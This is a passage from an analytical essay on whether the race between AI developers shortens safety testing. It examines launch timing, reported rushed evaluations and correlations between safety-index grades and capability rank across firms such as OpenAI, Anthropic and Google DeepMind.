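The data supported this. Structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

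Work on promising proteins took less time, but it should have taken longer if its quality was lower because those proteins are harder to work on, rather than because scientists were racing. Hill and Stein also looked at scientists with less reason to care about publishing first, such as those in structural genomics, a field of large projects that aimed to solve and share many structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists should have done just as badly on promising proteins.

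The tendency to work faster and less well on promising structures was weaker among them. Greater general skill or better equipment can't easily explain this, because the comparison is between promising and less promising structures within each group.

So competition lowered quality, but less among people with a different aim, as we would expect if mission and position work together. The study also resembles the AI race in that a poor structure mostly harms the people who use it later, much as an unsafe model mostly harms people outside the firm.

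However, these scientists differed in their jobs as well as their aims. Their employers wanted many structures in the archive and did not depend as much on being first. The result may therefore reflect different rewards more than different beliefs. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than their rivals do, but the company still has to win customers and satisfy investors. A developer whose investors didn't mind if it came second would be a closer match to these scientists.

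### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different predictions about when firms release their models, how outsiders rate their safety and what firms do with a lead. If a leading firm with a safety mission delays a model, the delay is consistent with at least three of the views, so it is weak evidence for any of them. Better evidence comes from what a firm with a safety mission does when it falls behind, and what a firm without one does when it gets far ahead.

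| View | Release timing | Safety ratings | Use of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lead makes caution affordable | The leader tests for less time when the second firm gets close | The leader's rating rises and falls with the size of its lead | Any firm with a big enough lead spends some of it on safety |
| Firms that are behind cut corners | Followers shorten their tests after a rival's launch, most of all when they could still catch up | Followers rate below the leader, whatever their missions | If the leader pauses, followers keep going and try to overtake it |
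| Mission predicts practice whatever the position | A safety-minded firm tests for just as long after a rival's launch | Ratings follow mission, and stay the same when ranks change | A safety-minded firm is equally careful with and without a lead, and other firms don't become careful when they get one |
| Mission and position work together | Every firm tests for less time under pressure, but a safety-minded firm still tests for longer than others in the same position | Safety-minded firms rate higher at the same rank, with the widest gap among leaders | A safety-minded firm spends more of its lead on caution than another firm would, and stops when the lead is gone |

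## What release dates after rivals' launches show

A rival's launch could affect both when a firm releases its next model and how much safety work it does first. These effects need separate checks because a firm can time a release to a rival's launch without skipping any tests. Suppose a firm plans to test a model from day 30 to day 60 and then release it, but a rival's launch prompts it to release on day 50. Its testing window, the time between a model being ready to test and its release, shrinks by a third. The firm loses ten days of testing if the tests were unfinished, but none if it had finished them on day 45 and was only waiting for a good moment to release. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from the release date alone.

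### Thirty-two launches

The table lists 32 of the main launches by five developers since February 2025. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI. The table omits most smaller models, the "Pro" versions and a few large models, including Google's Gemini 4. Adding them could only shorten the gaps between launches.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Days since a rival's last launch | Testing window or safety report, where known |
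|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | – | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Google DeepMind | late Mar 2025 | about 30 | Card on 16 Apr |
| Llama 4 | Meta | early Apr 2025 | about a week | Short report |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | about 10 | Probably days for some testers |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 36 | Card at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (final) | Google DeepMind | 17 Jun 2025 | 26 | Longer report in late June |
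| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 Jul 2025 | 22 | Card on 20 Aug |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 Aug 2025 | 27 | |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 2 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 53 | Under a week for two outside testers |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 Nov 2025 | 45 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | 6 | |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 17 | Several weeks with customers |
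| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 0 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 Feb 2026 | 14 | |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 14 | Card left out the Pro version |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 Apr 2026 | 34 | Report on 28 Apr |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 Apr 2026 | 8 | |
| Grok 4.3 (beta) | xAI | 17 Apr 2026 | 1 | |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 6 | |
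| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google DeepMind | 19 May 2026 | 26 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | 9 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 21 | |
| GPT-5.6 (limited release) | OpenAI | 26 Jun 2026 | 17 | |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 Jul 2026 | 12 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | early Sep 2026 | within 3 days of GPT-6 Astra | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 Sep 2026 | within 3 days of Fable 5.1 | Card at launch, revised 9 Sep |
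| Muse Wonder | Meta | 12 Oct 2026 | about 39 | Card at launch, full report promised |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 Nov 2026 | 28 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 Nov 2026 | 8 | |

Some of the gaps look suspiciously short, but short gaps are common when many firms launch often. If rivals make r launches a year at random times, the chance that at least one of them came in the t days before a given release is

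1 − e^(−r × t/365)

With 25 rival launches a year, a release has a 38% chance of falling within seven days after one of them.

What the dates show depends heavily on what counts as a launch. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 24 flagship releases by seven firms in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, a rate of 46 a year. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* reports 84 releases by ten firms in 2025. The table below shows the chance of a coincidence at each of these rates. The last two rows overstate it a little because their counts include a firm's own launches.

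| Rival launches a year | Chance of one in the previous 7 days | Chance of one in the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 24% | 4% |
| 25 | 38% | 7% |
| 46 | 59% | 12% |
| 84 | 80% | 21% |

The first row shows the rate of rival launches that an average firm in the launch table faced. At that rate, random timing would put about seven of the launches within a week after a rival's. Seven or eight actually were, depending on the exact dates in spring 2025. So the dates alone are no evidence that these firms respond to each other within a week.

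A response might take longer than a week. And if the launches had bunched together, something other than rivalry could have been the cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026, eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back on the market, but government officials had a say in both dates. Fable 5 was returning from a 19-day government suspension, according to the newsletter codingwithroby. Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* reports that GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 organisations vetted by the government, and more widely only after a Commerce Department review.

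Evidence that a rival caused a firm to hurry therefore has to come from sources other than release dates, such as what staff and testers have told reporters.

### The chatbots of 2023 and the week for GPT-4o

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Google, at least, was fairly clearly responding to ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) recalls that Google had sounded a "code red" over ChatGPT, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had warned of a threat to its search engine's future.

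An advertisement for Google's Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was about to begin with selected testers. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. Both firms were challengers, since Google was behind OpenAI in chatbots and Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology to compete with Google, the leader in search. But nobody has published how long either firm tested, and a mistake in an advertisement is poor evidence about safety work.

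The evidence about GPT-4o is better because it comes from people who did the testing. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, three people described pressure on the safety team to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the team had one week to complete it. One of the three said "we basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

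OpenAI replied, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, that the launch had been stressful for the team but that the company hadn't cut corners. In both accounts the schedule was tight, but they differ on whether a week was enough.

OpenAI was not far behind anyone at the time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had topped its index for roughly a year from March 2023, longer than any model since. GPT-4o came out soon after that lead ended. On the lead view, testing should get shorter at this point, especially since GPT-4 had been tested for about six months. However, the fixed launch date could also explain the shorter testing, since even a firm with no rivals can promise a date and then run out of time.

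### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious.

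OpenAI had lost the lead about two weeks earlier. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, at 142.7. The difference equals about seven weeks of progress, though the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Five days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released o3 and retook the lead with a score of 147.1. So OpenAI was slightly behind its main rival when the testers complained.

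That fits the idea that a close race shortens testing. But the newspaper described a change that had built up since 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so Google's launch in March 2025 can't have caused all of it. Releases had also become more frequent, and a firm that launches a model every two months can't test each one for six months unless it tests several at once.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

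### Whether automation makes up for lost time

Automation helps testers find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A person reading 200 a day would take 150 days. A computer running 1,000 at a time, at ten seconds each, would take five minutes, and another model can grade the answers.

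Many releases are also small updates. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, and much of what testers learned about the first model probably still applied to the second. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly think that giving outside testers the most basic access might be enough for a minor update, and they recommend deeper access for models with large jumps in capability.

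Automation saves time only on the work it replaces, though. If a full assessment needs 10 days of routine tests and 20 days of expert work, automating the routine tests to take one day cuts the total from 30 days to 21, so a five-day window would still be too short. The remaining work is hard to speed up because it depends on the test results. Automated tests mostly check for failures that somebody has already thought of. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, and can debug, adapt and repeat them.

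AI may eventually do much of the experts' work as well. OpenAI's engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose test results and evaluations, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*. That could save a lot of time, but relying on a model to interpret its own test results is risky when one purpose of the tests is to find out whether it can be trusted.

The reply works for small updates and routine tests but is weak for a new flagship. It also doesn't explain why testers felt rushed. If automation had made a few days enough, OpenAI's testers would probably have been less worried, although testers in any industry tend to want more time than they get.

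### A model without its card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without publishing a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google had promised such reports to the White House in 2023 and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the report was forthcoming, but it still hadn't published one by 9 April.

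The six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google's policy is to publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after general release, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The longer report followed in late June. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Fortune (2025) reports that Google denied going back on its commitments and said the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

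Google is only known to have left out the report. If its account is right, it did the tests on time and only wrote them up late, so it didn't shorten the testing window.

Google doesn't seem to have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in response to a rival either. The last rival launch in the table was about a month earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro put Google in first place, and Google may have hurried to take the lead, like the follower described earlier that suddenly has the best model. But this is a guess about Google's motive, and no leaked memo or anonymous tester supports it.

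Other developers were also late or brief that spring. Nolan and Kahn mention that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Because the three firms held quite different positions in the race, something that affected all of them is a more likely cause than the rank of any one. That could be the general intensity of competition, or it could be politics, since the Trump administration had cancelled an earlier executive order on AI and was promising lighter regulation. Comparing 2023 with 2025 therefore mixes the effects of a closer race and a more relaxed government.

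### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

The best evidence of a firm moving a launch because of a rival comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, going about three points ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index, a lead equal to roughly 11 weeks of progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and delayed several other projects so the company could concentrate on ChatGPT.

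Before the launch, sources in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* said that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but had moved the date forward, probably to the 9th, because of pressure from competitors. They were wrong by only two days, so they evidently knew the schedule.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but denied that it was the reason for launching that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn notes that this would mean the model was complete before Altman's memo.

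Both accounts could be mostly true. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could have moved up the release of a model that was nearly ready. If the original date was December 31, the release moved up by at most 20 days.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI cut any safety work in those days. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further, which isn't the same as testing it for danger. The weeks that customers spent with the model don't show that the safety work was done either, because those customers, including a legal start-up and a note-taking app, were mainly judging how well it worked. Simo insisted that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures. The episode strongly suggests that OpenAI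 timed the release in response to its rivals, but it is only weak evidence that the company cut safety work.

### Close finishes in 2026

*OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Chance is a poor explanation for this timing if firms are equally likely to launch at any time of the working day. With 25 rival launches a year spread over 2,000 working hours, a release would have about a 0.6% chance of coming within half an hour after one of them. If every firm prefers the same hour of the morning, the chance rises to about 10%, because the two launches need only fall on the same day. The two firms also had a reason to choose that week, since both were about to advertise during the Super Bowl, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades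 Claude*.

OpenAI released its model minutes after Anthropic's, so responding to that release can't have shortened its testing by more than minutes, unless OpenAI knew Anthropic's date in advance and worked towards it. But GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level of hacking risk in its safety framework, and safety experts told Fortune that this required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI disputed that its framework required them in that case (Fortune, 2026). The two firms were nearly level, with Epoch AI putting their models 0.3 points, or about eight days, apart.

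A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with a system card that covered the standard version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.4 Pro. Pro is the more capable version, by 1.7 points on Epoch's index. OpenAI was ahead of its American rivals again by then, so it wasn't trying to catch up.

GPT-6 Astra is a useful counterexample. OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure when it launched the model. At the start of September it was 0.8 points behind Anthropic, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes it as striving to regain the initiative. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counted four launches in 72 hours that week, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Yet OpenAI had already delayed the release in August to improve its security, and it first released Astra to a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as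 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It published the system card on launch day.

One small sign of haste is that OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the launch, according to the card's change log. OpenAI clarified which tests it had built only after training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. More time might have produced a clearer first version, though a firm that corrects its card in public is probably being more careful than one that leaves it uncorrected.

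Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, eight days before OpenAI replied with GPT-6.2 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called Fable 5.2 Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic had other reasons to launch in November. Its revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, and it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to most customers in stages, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and outside developers at the same time, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

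Early users complained quickly. One well-known entrepreneur called the model basically unusable within eight minutes, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Others found that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too early. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI said some reviewers had probably missed last-minute improvements and acknowledged that the experience could still be better.

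That reply defends the product but raises a question about safety testing. If OpenAI was still changing the model after reviewers had received it, safety tests on the earlier version may not exactly reflect how the released version behaves. Small changes may not matter, and OpenAI may have repeated the important tests. But the testing window should be measured from when the final version is ready, and for GPT-6.2 Astra that window may have been very short.

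### Who was in a hurry

Most of the cases with direct evidence of timing or haste involve OpenAI. Epoch's scores show how far OpenAI was behind its strongest rival just before each of these launches, counting one point as 26 days.

| OpenAI's launch | Strongest rival model | Points behind | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 11 weeks |
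| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 5 | 4 months |

In every row, OpenAI was behind but close enough to catch up, though in February it had been ahead until that same morning. This fits race models in which a follower takes risks while it can still win, and the view that a close race leaves no room for caution. It doesn't fit the idea that the firms furthest behind are the most reckless.

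However, the pattern could easily reflect which companies get press coverage. OpenAI is the most famous AI developer, and many of its former employees talk to journalists. A rushed test at a less prominent firm might never be reported. OpenAI has also been in or near first place for nearly the whole period, so these cases can't show whether its behaviour is typical of close challengers or particular to OpenAI.

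Late safety reports are spread more widely, and lateness seems to have little to do with a developer's rank. Google was late when it took the lead, xAI was late with Grok 4 when it was near the front, and Meta was late with Muse Spark when it was trying to catch up.

Anthropic is the most important comparison because of its founding mission, and its record is mixed. No group of its testers has complained to the press the way OpenAI's did. But Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its launch in September 2025. Anthropic was almost six points behind OpenAI at the time, and its mission did not ensure that outsiders had long to test the model.

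Less than a week of outside testing may have been normal, though. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch. Anthropic's own staff may also have tested Sonnet 4.5 for much longer. We can't tell whether Anthropic's position made any difference without knowing how long outsiders had to test the models it launched as a leader.

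### The missing dates

Six dates for each launch would go a long way towards an answer:

- when the developer finished the version it released
- when safety testing of that version began
- when testing ended
- when outside testers got access
- the launch date the developer had planned a month earlier
- the actual launch date.

The planned launch date matters most. If a firm keeps to its plan when rivals launch nothing but launches early after a rival's surprise launch, the rival is very probably the cause. Comparing a firm with itself also rules out its mission as the explanation, as in the weightlifting study. The testing dates would then show whether the firm launched earlier by shortening the tests or by shortening the time the model would have spent waiting.

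Researchers would also need to know what the testers did, because 50 people testing a model for ten days may examine it more thoroughly than five people testing it for 30. Researchers would also have to separate new flagship models from small updates, or the growing number of updates would look like a decline in care.

Even with perfect records, there have been too few launches to detect small differences in testing time. Suppose testing windows typically vary by about ten days around their average. About eight of the 32 launches in the table came within a week after a rival's. Comparing them with the other 24 would reliably reveal only a difference of about 11 days or more. Detecting a five-day difference would require about 63 launches in each group. At 46 releases a year, collecting that many would take just under three years if roughly half came within a week after a rival's.

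Outside testers could start part of this record now. Where their contracts allow it, they could publish the date their access began along with their results.

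## Whether safety ratings follow capability rank, and which causes which

Outsiders rarely learn how long a firm tested a model, but two groups regularly grade firms on a wider range of safety and disclosure practices. Each set of grades covers many firms at about the same date, so it can show whether the firms with the strongest models also have the best practices. If position in the race determines safety practice, ranking firms by capability and by safety grade should give similar orders.

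### Who gives the grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine firms on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, graded the firms on evidence the institute had gathered by 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, a D is worth 1, a C 2 and a B 3.

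Most of the evidence comes from what firms publish, and the institute can't check their claims. A firm that tests well in private may therefore get the same grade as one that barely tests. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

A more awkward problem for comparing mission with position is that some of the index's indicators come close to grading the mission itself. Firms get credit for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, for leaders who talk publicly about catastrophic risks, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A firm with a safety mission will tend to do well on these indicators even if it tests its models no better than anyone else.

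Cooperating with the index also affects a firm's rating. Five of the nine firms answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. Answering counts as an indicator and gives the experts more information. xAI had always answered before but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute hopes the index will put reputational pressure on firms. A firm that sells itself as careful has more reputation to lose, so it may work harder for a good grade.

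*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, which makes this index easier to reproduce than the institute's. But it measures openness more than safety, so a company can outscore one with stronger tests if it publishes its results and the other doesn't. Only ten of the indicators directly concern the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

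A company's effort also affects its score. Companies gained almost ten points on average after they saw their first scores and discussed them with the team. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral didn't submit reports, so the team compiled theirs from public sources.

### Nine firms in June 2026

The table lists the institute's scores alongside each firm's best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of 3 June, using Epoch AI's data. Z.ai is a Chinese developer.

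| Firm | Safety score | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 157.7 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 161.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 154.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 152.6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 150.9 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 153.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 152.1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
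| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 149.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n firms and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences here add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 72/720 = 0.90. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match at least this well only about once in 1,000 times. Nine firms are too few to measure the correlation precisely (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.98). The correlation also can't show what causes it.

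The result also depends on how one measures capability. Stanford HAI's annual report on AI (2026) lists the March ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Six of the nine firms appear there, with xAI second and OpenAI only fourth. For those six, ρ is 0.60 with Arena's ratings and 0.94 with Epoch's scores.

### Eight firms in November 2025

The firms ranked differently in capability half a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) rated eight firms on evidence up to 8 November, a cut-off that Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* also gives. xAI was then third in capability and Meta was last.

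| Firm | Safety score | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 146.93 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 150.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 145.84 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 146.91 | 3 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 141.29 | 7 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 133.03 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 144.99 | 5 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 8 | 144.77 | 6 | 4 |

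The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. Even this figure is fragile, because only 0.02 points separated Anthropic from xAI in capability, and ρ would fall to 0.69 if they changed places.

Most of the agreement between safety ratings and capability rank comes from the gap between the top three firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the rest. Among the other five firms in November, ρ is only 0.2. The top three are all rich American companies that keep their best models' weights private, while many of the others are Chinese or release open weights. Nationality and openness could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of position.

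### The transparency scores

The results are similar on the transparency index for eight of the same firms. The capability scores below are for the models Wan and colleagues assessed, which were the firms' flagships in May 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives those for Meta and Mistral.

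| Firm | Transparency score | Transparency rank | Capability score | Capability rank | d² | Risk and mitigation indicators met, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 143.0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 144.6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 147.1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 139.7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 133.0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 139.6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
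| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 135.3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 139.1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Here the squared rank differences add up to 22 and ρ is 0.74. The last column is closer to safety practice than the total is, and it shows a different pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI each meet seven, while Google, which ranked between them in capability, meets only three. Position in the race explains that pattern poorly, and mission explains it better only if OpenAI's founding purpose counts as a safety mission.

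The correlation disappears when the comparison includes firms outside the frontier. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, far above every firm in the table. Epoch AI lists no scores for their models, but IBM reported a cost of $10 million for its model and Writer reported $7–8 million, so their models are probably weaker than the frontier firms' models. If all three firms rank below the eight in the table, ρ for the 11 firms is about −0.3.

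These three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. They also have less commercial reason than firms competing for the lead to keep their training data and computing power secret, and much of the index concerns those topics. The race could therefore make firms less open even if it doesn't make them less careful.

Wan and colleagues conclude in a Stanford HAI article that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. They point out that some companies disclose nothing in areas where others disclose nearly everything. But companies in different positions face different incentives, so these differences don't prove that free choice is the cause.

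### Firms with the same capability and different grades

The best test in these tables compares firms that were about equally capable but had very different safety scores. In November 2025, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were within 1.1 points of one another on Epoch's index, or about four weeks of progress. Their safety scores were 2.67, 1.17 and 2.08.

Position can't explain such large differences between firms that were so close together, and mission can't explain all of them either. Google DeepMind doesn't have a founding safety mission, yet it scored 0.91 above xAI. Google's size, its long experience with regulators and its older research staff are all plausible reasons for that gap. Anthropic scored a further 0.59 above Google, which a safety mission might explain.

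In June 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba had the largest differences between their safety and capability ranks. Z.ai ranked higher on safety than on capability, and Alibaba did the reverse. Their safety scores were only 0.01 apart, so these differences mean little. If the two firms swapped places in the safety ranking, ρ would rise to 0.95. Neither firm has published a safety framework, so the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek is under the same regulation and got an F, so regulation can't be the only cause.

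In November 2025, Meta was the clearest exception to the pattern of safety ratings following capability rank. It was more than eight points behind the next firm in capability. If being far behind made firms careless, Meta should have ranked last on safety, but it ranked ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Anthropic's grade as it approached the lead

The index has graded Anthropic since its first edition in late 2024. A forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes a summary in which Anthropic got a C and the other five firms a D+ or lower.

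| Edition | Anthropic's grade | Anthropic's safety rank | Anthropic's capability rank | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | C | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Winter 2025 | C+ (2.67) | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | 1 | 2 | 4.0 |

Anthropic ranked first on safety in all three editions of the index without leading in capability, so it didn't need the lead to get the best grade. But these grades can't show whether taking the lead changed its practice, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI on 9 June 2026, six days after the institute's cut-off. Its managers may have felt they were ahead earlier, because they already had the more capable Mythos system, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

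The steady total also hides changes that nearly cancel out. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's grade rose in four domains and fell in two:

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ |

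The rise in Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks is surprising, because in February the company had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, and the institute criticised that decision in its report. The grade covers much more than that promise, including how a firm identifies and analyses risks, and Anthropic may have improved in those areas. A single grade is too broad to show whether competition weakened a particular commitment.

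Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28.

### What changed between the two editions

Comparing each firm with itself, as in the weightlifting study, holds its founding mission constant. The table shows how the eight firms in both editions changed between November and June.

| Firm | Change in safety score | Change in capability score |
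|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | +19.5 |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | +10.8 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | +11.4 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | +8.8 |
| Alibaba | −0.11 | +8.8 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | +9.6 |
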